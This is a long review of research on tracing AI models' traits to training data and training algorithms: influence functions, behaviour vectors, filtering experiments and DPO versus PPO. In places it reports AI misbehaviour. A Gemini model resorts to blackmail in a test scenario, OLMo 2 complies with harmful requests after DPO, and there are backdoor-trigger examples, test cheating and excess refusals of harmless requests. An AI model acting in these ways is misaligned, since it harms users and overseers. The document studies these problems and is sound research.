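Here θ* stands for the weights of the trained model, and f is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as a reward model's error on a set of test comparisons. The loss on example i is ℓᵢ. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying an example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would move if the example counted for more, which is farther in directions where the loss is flatter. The influence is the rate at which f changes as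 the example counts for more. Removing one of n examples reduces its weight in the average loss by 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −influence/n.

We can check the formula on a model with a single weight, θ. Suppose we fit θ to ten numbers with the loss (θ − x)²/2, so its best value is their average, which is 5. One of the numbers is 14. The gradient of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9, H is 1, and if f is θ itself, the influence is 9. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by 9/10 = 0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the true drop is 1.

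The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of large neural networks, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the estimates were unstable or inaccurate. The Hessian is also enormous. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) kept a reward model's original weights fixed and trained 42 million added ones, and the Hessian for the added weights alone would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

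Min and colleagues approximate the influence scores using only gradients, and they compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, compared with 29 for the method they built on, and calculating the scores afterwards took 92 seconds.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic answer. After training a reward model on each version, they estimated how much each comparison had raised the model's error on a small clean set. For the length version, the clean set contained comparisons in which the chosen answer was helpful and short.

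The influence scores rated a flipped comparison as more suspicious than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy (AUCs of 0.80 and 0.711). Simpler scores, such as a comparison's similarity to the clean set or the reward model's uncertainty about it, had AUCs of about 0.6. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the more helpful answer in each pair, and treated disagreement with the label as a sign that it had been flipped. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores caught 5.3% more of the length flips and 14.8% more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o.

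The researchers had made these flips themselves. To look for real errors, they applied the length version to the original labels and had people check the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores. People judged 47 of the labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. Among 100 randomly chosen comparisons, they judged 13 labels wrong. A developer could use such a list to decide which labels to review first, but deleting everything on it would also remove many correct labels.

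The result also depends on the clean set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, Nvidia's HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62. A high influence score therefore means that a comparison works against one particular set of judgments, and the same comparison could score low with a different set.

Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the suspect comparisons and retrained the reward model, which became more accurate on the clean sets. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had used the same sets to choose which labels to flip. They did not then train an assistant.

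### A direction for one unwanted behavior

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained an assistant and studied a behavior that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refuses many harmful requests, but after DPO it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, which it almost never did before DPO. Standard safety tests would probably miss the problem because they leave out such instructions.

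Their method compares directions inside the model. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Xiao and Aranguri averaged these over all the tokens of a response, always using the model as it was before DPO, and computed two kinds of difference:

behavior vector = activations(response after DPO) − activations(response before DPO)

comparison vector = activations(chosen response) − activations(rejected response)

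The researchers averaged the behavior vectors of 150 prompts that triggered the unwanted behavior. To check that the average captured this behavior, they added a multiple of it to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model then complied with 29% of harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, up from zero. Its answers to harmful requests without a formatting instruction hardly changed.

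Next they ranked all 378,341 comparisons by how closely each one matched this vector in direction, measured by cosine similarity. In most of the top-ranked comparisons, the request was harmful, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. OLMo 2's developers had drawn the responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them with a rubric. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, so whenever GPT-4o gave the best grade to a response that complied with a harmful request, the dataset could teach the model to comply.

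To test whether these comparisons caused the behavior, Xiao and Aranguri removed them or switched their labels, then reran DPO. They did the same with comparisons ranked by gradients, ranked by an AI judge that scored how toxic each response was, or picked at random. The table gives the share of harmful responses to 120 test prompts, with 100 responses to each. After ordinary DPO, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

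| How comparisons were ranked | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| AI judge | $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Behavior vector | $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing 30,000 comparisons selected with the behavior vector, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful behavior by 63%, and switching their labels instead cut it by 78%. Removing the same number at random made little difference. This is strong evidence that the selected comparisons contributed to the behavior.

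It is less clear that the behavior vector is the best way to find the comparisons behind a trait. With 3,000 removals, the gradients and the AI judge both did better than the vector. The three random removals should have had almost no effect, but their results differ by up to 1.5 points. The paper's error margins reflect variation among test prompts, not training runs, so the 0.75-point gap between the vector and the judge at 30,000 removals could easily be chance. The vector's clearest advantage is its lower cost, excluding retraining.

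Switching 30,000 labels at random also brought the harmful rate down, to 4.96%, so part of the 78% may come from weakening the training in general. Switching labels lowered accuracy on grade-school math from 72.5% to about 68% with every ranking method, and false refusals rose. Removing comparisons instead left math scores unchanged.

Xiao and Aranguri then looked at which of the 20 source models had written the chosen responses in the top 3,000. InternLM-2.5-20B had 1.87% of its chosen responses there, more than twice the average rate. They removed every comparison containing a response from the four most over-represented models, and the harmful rate fell to 2.33%. In the AI judge's ranking, four other models were the most over-represented, and doing the same for them lowered the rate to 3.03%. Removing either group eliminated most of the behavior, so neither group can be its only source.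 Xiao and Aranguri don't report a run that removed four randomly chosen models, which would show how much of the drop comes from training on less data.

The same vectors can also reveal changes that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts and random comparisons and grouped them by how closely their vectors matched. One group linked short greetings to comparisons in which the longer reply had won. After DPO, replies to greetings averaged about 34 tokens, up from 20. Another group linked bold headings to comparisons that favored them, and after DPO the model used about six times as much bold text. A person still has to read each group to see what its members have in common.

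### Planted examples and a small retraining test

Li and colleagues also compare directions inside the model, using a method they call representation gradient tracing. For each example, they take the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize the request, and the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that response. They then rank training examples by how similar both are to those of the unwanted output.

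One attribution method was tested on deliberately contaminated data. In one test, 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. When the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer, the 100 training examples the method ranked highest all came from those 250. For the best of six earlier methods, only 45% did. Results were nearly as good for examples with a hidden trigger and for examples with false facts, such as the wrong chemical symbol for silver. The earlier methods did poorly partly because short responses tend to produce larger gradients, so length distorts attribution much as it distorts reward models.

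Planted examples are easy to find, though. They differ sharply from the ordinary examples around them and were of the same kind as the test prompts, so a method that only searched for similar text might also do well. Li and colleagues also did not retrain the models without the examples they had found.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to explain what an example teaches a model as well as how much. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. First they predicted how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't", using 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and each feature's weight shows whether it goes with refusing or complying. Then they simulated one small training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and recorded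 how these weights changed.

Many examples affected features that had little to do with their subject. A refusal to write a story about killing a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended, but it also strengthened the link between refusal and questions about religious or ethnic groups. Side effects like this could be one way safety data causes false refusals.

The weighted sum was right about whether the model would refuse in only 64% to 70% of cases, so the weights roughly describe the model's behavior. Habibi and colleagues also ran a small retraining test. A model trained on all 200 examples handled 79.5% of 200 test prompts correctly, refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. After people reviewed the flagged examples and removed those with misplaced effects, a new model handled 84% correctly, a gain of nine prompts. The model without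 any of this training scored 85%, though it refused fewer harmful requests. The test had no control with randomly removed examples and used one training run per condition.

| Method | Behavior studied | Retraining after changing the flagged data |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Min and colleagues) | Planted label flips, then real labels checked by people | Reward model only |
| Behavior vector (Xiao and Aranguri) | Arose in ordinary DPO | Yes, with random controls |
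| Representation gradients (Li and colleagues) | Planted examples | No |
| Symbolic attribution (Habibi and colleagues) | Refusal after fine-tuning on 200 examples | Yes, one small test without a random control |

### When the size of a gradient is enough

None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in that setting by teaching a small model a nonsense habit. Early in training, some of the model's answers earned a bonus if they contained a made-up word, and the model learned to give that word in reply to another one. In an earlier, similar setup, removing the answers that had earned the bonus and retraining made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the rewarded answers were known to cause the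 habit.

Standard attribution methods found the training steps at which the model was learning, but not the answers responsible for the habit. About 40% of the answers they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% expected by chance. But Nautiyal did about as well by ranking the answers by gradient size alone, without any information about the habit. This form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all have the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so large gradients marked the steps at which the model was learning anything at all.

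When Nautiyal scored individual answers and controlled for their fluency, the results changed from run to run. The direction of the gradient identified answers with the habit in two of three training runs, and its size did so in a different two. Scoring a new set of answers from one of the same models turned a positive result into a null one. The study used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters and an artificial habit, but most attribution studies could easily include a ranking by gradient size as a control.

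### Filtering that fails

If attribution works, a developer should be able to remove a trait by removing the examples behind it. In 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data in this way often fails. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had made filtering look promising by reporting that versions of Gemini with no training after SFT behave much like the released versions on safety tests.

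The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when summarizing documents from that year. In a contrived test scenario, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. To find the source of these traits, the team fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 data, keeping the prompts the same across runs but using answers from different models.

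The new model showed the date confusion and the blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely did not when they came from the Olmo data, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Negative emotion decreased when the prompts changed, regardless of where the answers came from.

The team then mixed the two sets of answers. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the date confusion, and doing the reverse removed it. Swapping the answers to 540 role-play prompts had the same effects on blackmail. But when the team deleted the 734 or 540 prompts and kept Gemini's answers for the remaining ones, the traits hardly changed.

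The team had started with seven possible reasons for the failure of filtering, and the experiments made some of them less likely.

| Possible reason | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Filters miss very mild examples, which teach the stronger form | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, in which a related model's text passes on its traits whatever the text is about | Less likely, since the model that wrote the answers and the one that learned from them had different starting weights |
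| The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and some examples tell it to be Gemini | Unlikely in its simplest form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them, and adopts that assistant's other traits | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, open for negative emotion |
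| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, open for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would remove it | Wrong for blackmail and date confusion, though pretraining seems to contribute to negative emotion |

The case against subliminal learning is not conclusive. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a trait that passed between different families of models and persisted after the whole dataset was paraphrased. The DeepMind results are also preliminary, and the team published them as an informal update. The Olmo model never blackmailed anyone in the test, possibly because it was not capable enough to see the opportunity.

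Other researchers have had similar trouble with filters. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, an AI auditor removed one more example from data that had already passed a keyword filter, but the average rate of the unwanted behavior over three runs did not fall (35.5% before, 41.8% after). When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, deleting the tokens that expressed a trait worked less reliably for broad traits than other remedies did. One of those remedies, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, so the model can treat the trait as something the user wanted rather than a general habit.

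Filtering can work well when it targets knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data, and their largest model was as weak at medicine as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. A model can't easily learn medical facts from text about other subjects, but it may be able to learn a manner from almost any answer written that way.

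### What it means to say that a trait comes from certain examples

Suppose 1,000 examples teach a habit and any 100 of them would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so the ideal test gives every example an effect of zero. Removing 800 changes nothing either, but training without all 1,000 would show that they are the source of the habit. The DeepMind team makes this point about attribution in general. Most methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples, which is little help in tracing a trait that many parts of the data can teach. Sycophancy may be such a trait. Nautiyal cites research by Blank and colleagues (2026), who found sycophancy so widespread in a preference dataset that filtering it out meant removing much of the data.

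Attribution worked better for OLMo 2 partly because the behavior was almost absent before DPO. The model had to learn it from the comparisons, and the responsible ones shared a pattern in which a compliant answer had beaten a refusal. Still, more than a third of the behavior remained after 30,000 comparisons were removed. The experiment supports the claim that those comparisons increased the behavior, but not that they were its only source.

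Whether a trait came from particular examples also depends on what would have taken their place. Replacing Gemini's answers to prompts about dates with another model's answers removed the date confusion, but leaving those prompts out of the data would not have removed it. The effect of replacing examples is often more useful for a developer to know, since it suggests adding examples of the wanted behavior instead of only deleting bad ones. In preference data, switching the label is enough when the better response is already in the pair.

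The difference also matters for the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models, because part of the company's remedy was to filter out creature words. If the habit works like Gemini's date confusion, playful answers that mention no creatures could still teach a model the style that goblins are part of, and the model might keep mentioning goblins.

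## Does the data or the training algorithm decide how a model behaves?

Researchers use data attribution to look for the training examples behind a trait, taking the algorithm as given. They can also keep the examples and change the algorithm. In the formula for the ideal model, β makes no difference if raters split evenly, and the labels make almost none if β is very large. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether the data or the algorithm matters more. That depends on how much real datasets differ and how far real algorithms depart from the ideal.

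### Opinions learned by imitation

The best evidence that the data determines how a model behaves comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the algorithm has little influence because the model learns to imitate examples. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, on two public datasets. WildChat's English training set has about 256,000 real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 training examples, which an older OpenAI model generated from a seed set of 175 written by people. Both datasets are meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold opinions.

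On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The WildChat shift was nearly complete after 9% of the run, or about 540 steps. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, so the shift may have come even earlier.

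The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. Among examples close in subject to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a closer look at 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. This suggests that about 45% of WildChat's examples on these topics are refusals, so the model probably became more neutral partly by learning to refuse.

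GPT-3.5 presumably learned to decline requests during OpenAI's own post-training. One model's training data can therefore carry the effects of the algorithm that trained another model, so the effects of data and algorithm become hard to separate over several generations of models.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Bhatia and colleagues' models are small, but Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, mentioned earlier, suggest the same conclusion for commercial models. The interpretability team trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's own mixture of data. It then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

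Some tests posed a dilemma in a single prompt and recorded whether the model made the wrong choice and whether it noticed it was being tested. Others counted refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones. In a coding test, the model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it could not edit, and an AI rater checked whether it cheated. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and had AI raters check the answers for a list of behaviors.

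The two versions scored more similarly than the team had expected. The team concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together produce most of Gemini's safety-related behavior, and that supervised fine-tuning is a good stage at which to try to change it.

The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or for future versions of Gemini, and that many of the behaviors flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. The result also doesn't show how much of the behavior came from the fine-tuning data, because every version shared the same pretraining. The tests did not measure length, warmth or formatting, which preference training is more likely to affect. OLMo 2 began complying with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction only after DPO, so later training stages can affect safety in other models.

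Editing the data may not remove a trait, even if the trait enters during supervised fine-tuning. The same team found this when it deleted the examples that seemed responsible.

### How small is a "minimal" change?

Bhatia and colleagues went on to train their fine-tuned models on preference comparisons. They used about 61,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, the same number from UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks model answers by AI ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They compared three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model. SimPO minimizes

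−log σ( β · log π(chosen) / length − β · log π(rejected) / length − γ )

Each length is the number of tokens in that response, so a long answer is not at a disadvantage just for having more tokens. γ is the margin by which the chosen response should beat the rejected one. In SimPO, β only scales the comparison and does not penalize distance from a starting model.

The researchers conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no" change in a model's values. The table shows how much the average probabilities of supportive and opposing answers changed after training on UltraFeedback.

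| Topic | PPO: support / oppose | DPO: support / oppose | SimPO: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Climate action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

Several of these changes are not minimal. SimPO made answers on climate action 27 points more supportive, and its effect on immigration was slightly larger than that of supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca (0.18 against 0.15). All the changes are smaller than WildChat's 0.38, which still supports the broader claim that supervised fine-tuning matters more.

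The algorithms also moved opinions in different directions. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers on immigration and climate into supportive ones, while DPO turned them mostly into opposing ones. All three used the same comparisons, so the labels alone can't have set the direction.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a small value gap between chosen and rejected answers. They describe each answer by its probabilities of supporting, staying neutral and opposing, and measure the straight-line distance between the two answers in a pair. Answers rated (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) are 0.14 apart, while a fully supportive and a fully opposing answer are 1.41 apart. In both datasets, the two answers in most pairs were close together and differed mainly in wordiness, tone or style.

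A small gap explains why the comparisons don't teach a particular opinion, but not why neutral answers became less common under every algorithm. One possible reason is that preference training rewards answering the question. A model that had learned from WildChat to refuse would then refuse less, so its answers would look less neutral even if no comparison favored either side.

### The same pairs under three algorithms

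Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the algorithms can change a model's opinions when the chosen and rejected answers express widely different values. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger Alibaba model, answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always the chosen one. In the other, the researchers swapped the labels. They then trained the same starting models on each version with all three algorithms.

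The table below averages the paper's results over its 11 topics. Each number is the increase in the probability of the stance that the labels favored.

| Starting model | Stance the labels favored | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
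| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-3B after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3-3B after Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

For models trained first on WildChat, the choice of algorithm made a large difference. DPO changed their opinions a lot, SimPO changed them modestly when the labels favored support, and PPO hardly changed them. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.84 when the labels favored support and its opposition by 0.90 when they favored opposition. With the same data, PPO changed each figure by no more than 0.01.

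That order doesn't hold for the model first trained on Alpaca, where PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. These figures are less certain than the others because the paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying mistake. If the figures are right for either model, an algorithm's effect depends on the data the model was trained on beforehand.

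PPO may have a small effect because a model that has learned to decline questions about immigration seldom writes an answer opposing immigration, so the reward model rarely has one to score. DPO can use the opposing answers already in the dataset. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, which would give PPO more opinionated answers to learn from. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they report that reducing the penalty's weight, β, allowed larger changes.

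The penalty can't easily explain the difference between PPO and DPO, though. DPO has the same penalty built into its loss, and the researchers set β at 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so by the formula PPO should have been free to move further. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is a more likely cause. It was 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO, 20 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed settings recommended in earlier work, including Ivison and colleagues (2024) for DPO. The comparison therefore shows what a developer using common settings might get, but not how much of the difference comes from the algorithms themselves.

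The learning rate might also explain SimPO's small effect. Bhatia and colleagues argue that SimPO stops adjusting the model once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by the margin γ. As support, they report that the changes in stance stayed about the same across a wide range of margins. But if the margin were what stopped training, a larger one should have let the model change more.

The results on ordinary data also limit the value-gap explanation. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 on UltraFeedback and by 0.24 on the pairs designed to increase it. PPO raised it by 0.20 and 0.05. If these figures come from the same starting model, as they appear to, both methods changed opinions more with UltraFeedback's ordinary comparisons than with the designed pairs. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so a slow learning rate had more steps to take effect. The value-gap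 explanation works much better for DPO, which raised support by 0.01 on UltraFeedback and 0.44 on the designed pairs.

### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also describe β in DPO in a way that conflicts with the standard formula. They write that smaller values keep the model closer to its starting point and larger values allow bigger changes. For PPO they say the opposite, although the two methods use β for the same purpose. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO loss shows which account is right. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The loss on that pair is −log σ(βΔ), and the strength of its push to increase Δ is

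β / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If raters prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, the pairs labeled that way raise Δ and the other 40% lower it. The two effects balance when βΔ = ln 1.5, so Δ settles at 0.405/β, which is 0.81 at β = 0.5 and 4.05 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore moves the model further, as it does in PPO.

The designed pairs are a special case because their labels always favor the same stance. So Δ keeps growing for as long as training continues, and the effect of β depends on when training stops.

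| Progress so far | Push at β = 0.5 | Push at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training (Δ = 0) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Later (Δ = 10) | 0.003 | 0.027 |

The larger β pushes five times harder early in training, but the smaller one pushes about eight times harder later. A short run could therefore show bigger changes at a larger β, as Bhatia and colleagues report from their test, although their explanation reverses the role of the penalty. Many optimizers rescale their updates, which would weaken the larger β's early advantage. Raising β to let a model move further from its starting point would probably have the opposite effect in a long run on ordinary, mixed labels.

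### Putting the choices on one scale

Few studies change both the data and the algorithm and measure the same trait. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups of participants and also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of those answers from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation, so an answer counts as good only if its reward is above the average.

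Both methods used the participants' toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together. Compared with the untrained models, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084 and GRPO by 0.029. The table lists the toxicity gap alongside those from the study's other experiments.

| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Women or men | 0.035 |
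| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Combining ratings | Keep all of them or take the majority | 0.084 |
| Algorithm | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

The choice of algorithm produced a gap about four times as large as the raters' gender did. But the ranking depends on which options the researchers compared. If the third row compared keeping all ratings with keeping only unanimous ones, its gap would be 0.203 and the algorithm would come second. Training on a different quality also had a sizable effect. Models trained with DPO on toxicity ratings alone were 0.097 less toxic than those trained on emotional-awareness ratings alone.

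The rows aren't strictly comparable either, since the first three use models trained only on toxicity ratings and the last uses models trained on two qualities at once.

A more serious problem is that GRPO may hardly have trained the models. Ali and colleagues base its reward on participants' ratings, from 1.0 when a participant strongly disagreed that an answer was toxic to 0 when they strongly agreed. Those ratings exist only for the answers participants saw, but GRPO needs a score for every new answer the model writes. The paper does not explain where those scores came from. If every new answer to a prompt received the same score, the model would have nothing to learn from.

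Tests of general knowledge suggest that something like this may have happened. On 1,000 questions, each of the seven models trained with GRPO scored within two questions of its untrained version. Training with DPO on the same ratings changed scores by up to 22 questions. Two models can get the same number of questions right and still answer differently, but changes as small as GRPO's are unusual. The 0.139 gap may therefore reflect the difference between a model that training changed and one that it barely changed.

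### When a model produces its own comparisons

Many developers now collect comparisons in rounds, a method called online preference learning. In each round, the model writes new pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the model trains on those choices. The training algorithm therefore helps generate the data for the next round, so a small bias in one round can grow in later ones.

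In the earlier example of warm replies, one round of ideal training at β = 0.5 raised the model's share of them from 50% to 69%. If each later round uses the previous round's model as its reference, and the judge's mild preference and β stay the same, the share rises to 84%, then 92%, then 96%. Four rounds at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.125.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, looked for this drift in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained it by DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, then ran four online rounds of 5,000 new prompts each. They picked the winning responses with a separate reward model in one version and with the model's own DPO score in another.

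The researchers had GPT-4o infer which feature, such as clarity, conciseness or harmlessness, best explained each choice in the starting comparisons. GPT-4o also identified the most prominent features in the trained models' answers. Over the four rounds, the mix of features in both versions' answers moved steadily away from the starting model's. Both versions also became worse at favoring the more harmless and honest answer in a standard set of pairs. The next table gives the average length of the answers and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred them to GPT-4's, after a correction for length.

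| Training | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 901 | 7.6% |
| One round of DPO on the starting comparisons | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| Four online rounds, separate reward model | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| Four online rounds, model's own score | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Four online rounds, feature mix held steady | 1,187 | 15.2% |

The model that judged its own answers became the wordiest, with answers more than two and a half times as long as after supervised fine-tuning. The two online versions differed in penalty strength as well as in judge: β was 0.01 with the separate reward model and 0.1 without it. By the formula, the smaller β should have let the model change more, but that model's answers were shorter, so the judge probably affected length more than β did.

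For the last row, Kim and colleagues tried to keep the mix of features in the starting comparisons. They trained a classifier to guess which feature should matter for each new prompt, then adjusted its guesses to match that mix. GPT-4o turned the features into system prompts, and the model answered each new prompt twice, under two different system prompts. Four rounds of this kept answers short and improved the model's judgments of harmlessness and honesty. Assigning features at random gave a win rate of 11.6%, and using the classifier's guesses without the adjustment gave 12.5%, so the adjustment accounted for much of the gain.

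The researchers call the starting data human preferences, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI model, so the method can preserve that model's biases as well as its preferences. The method also covers only the features the researchers listed.

Changing the reward or the loss did less to limit the growth in answer length than changing the instructions under which the model wrote its candidate answers. With no correction, answers averaged 1,709 characters. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's scores reduced the average to 1,689, and a version of DPO that corrects for length reduced it to 1,613. Changing the instructions reduced it to 1,187.
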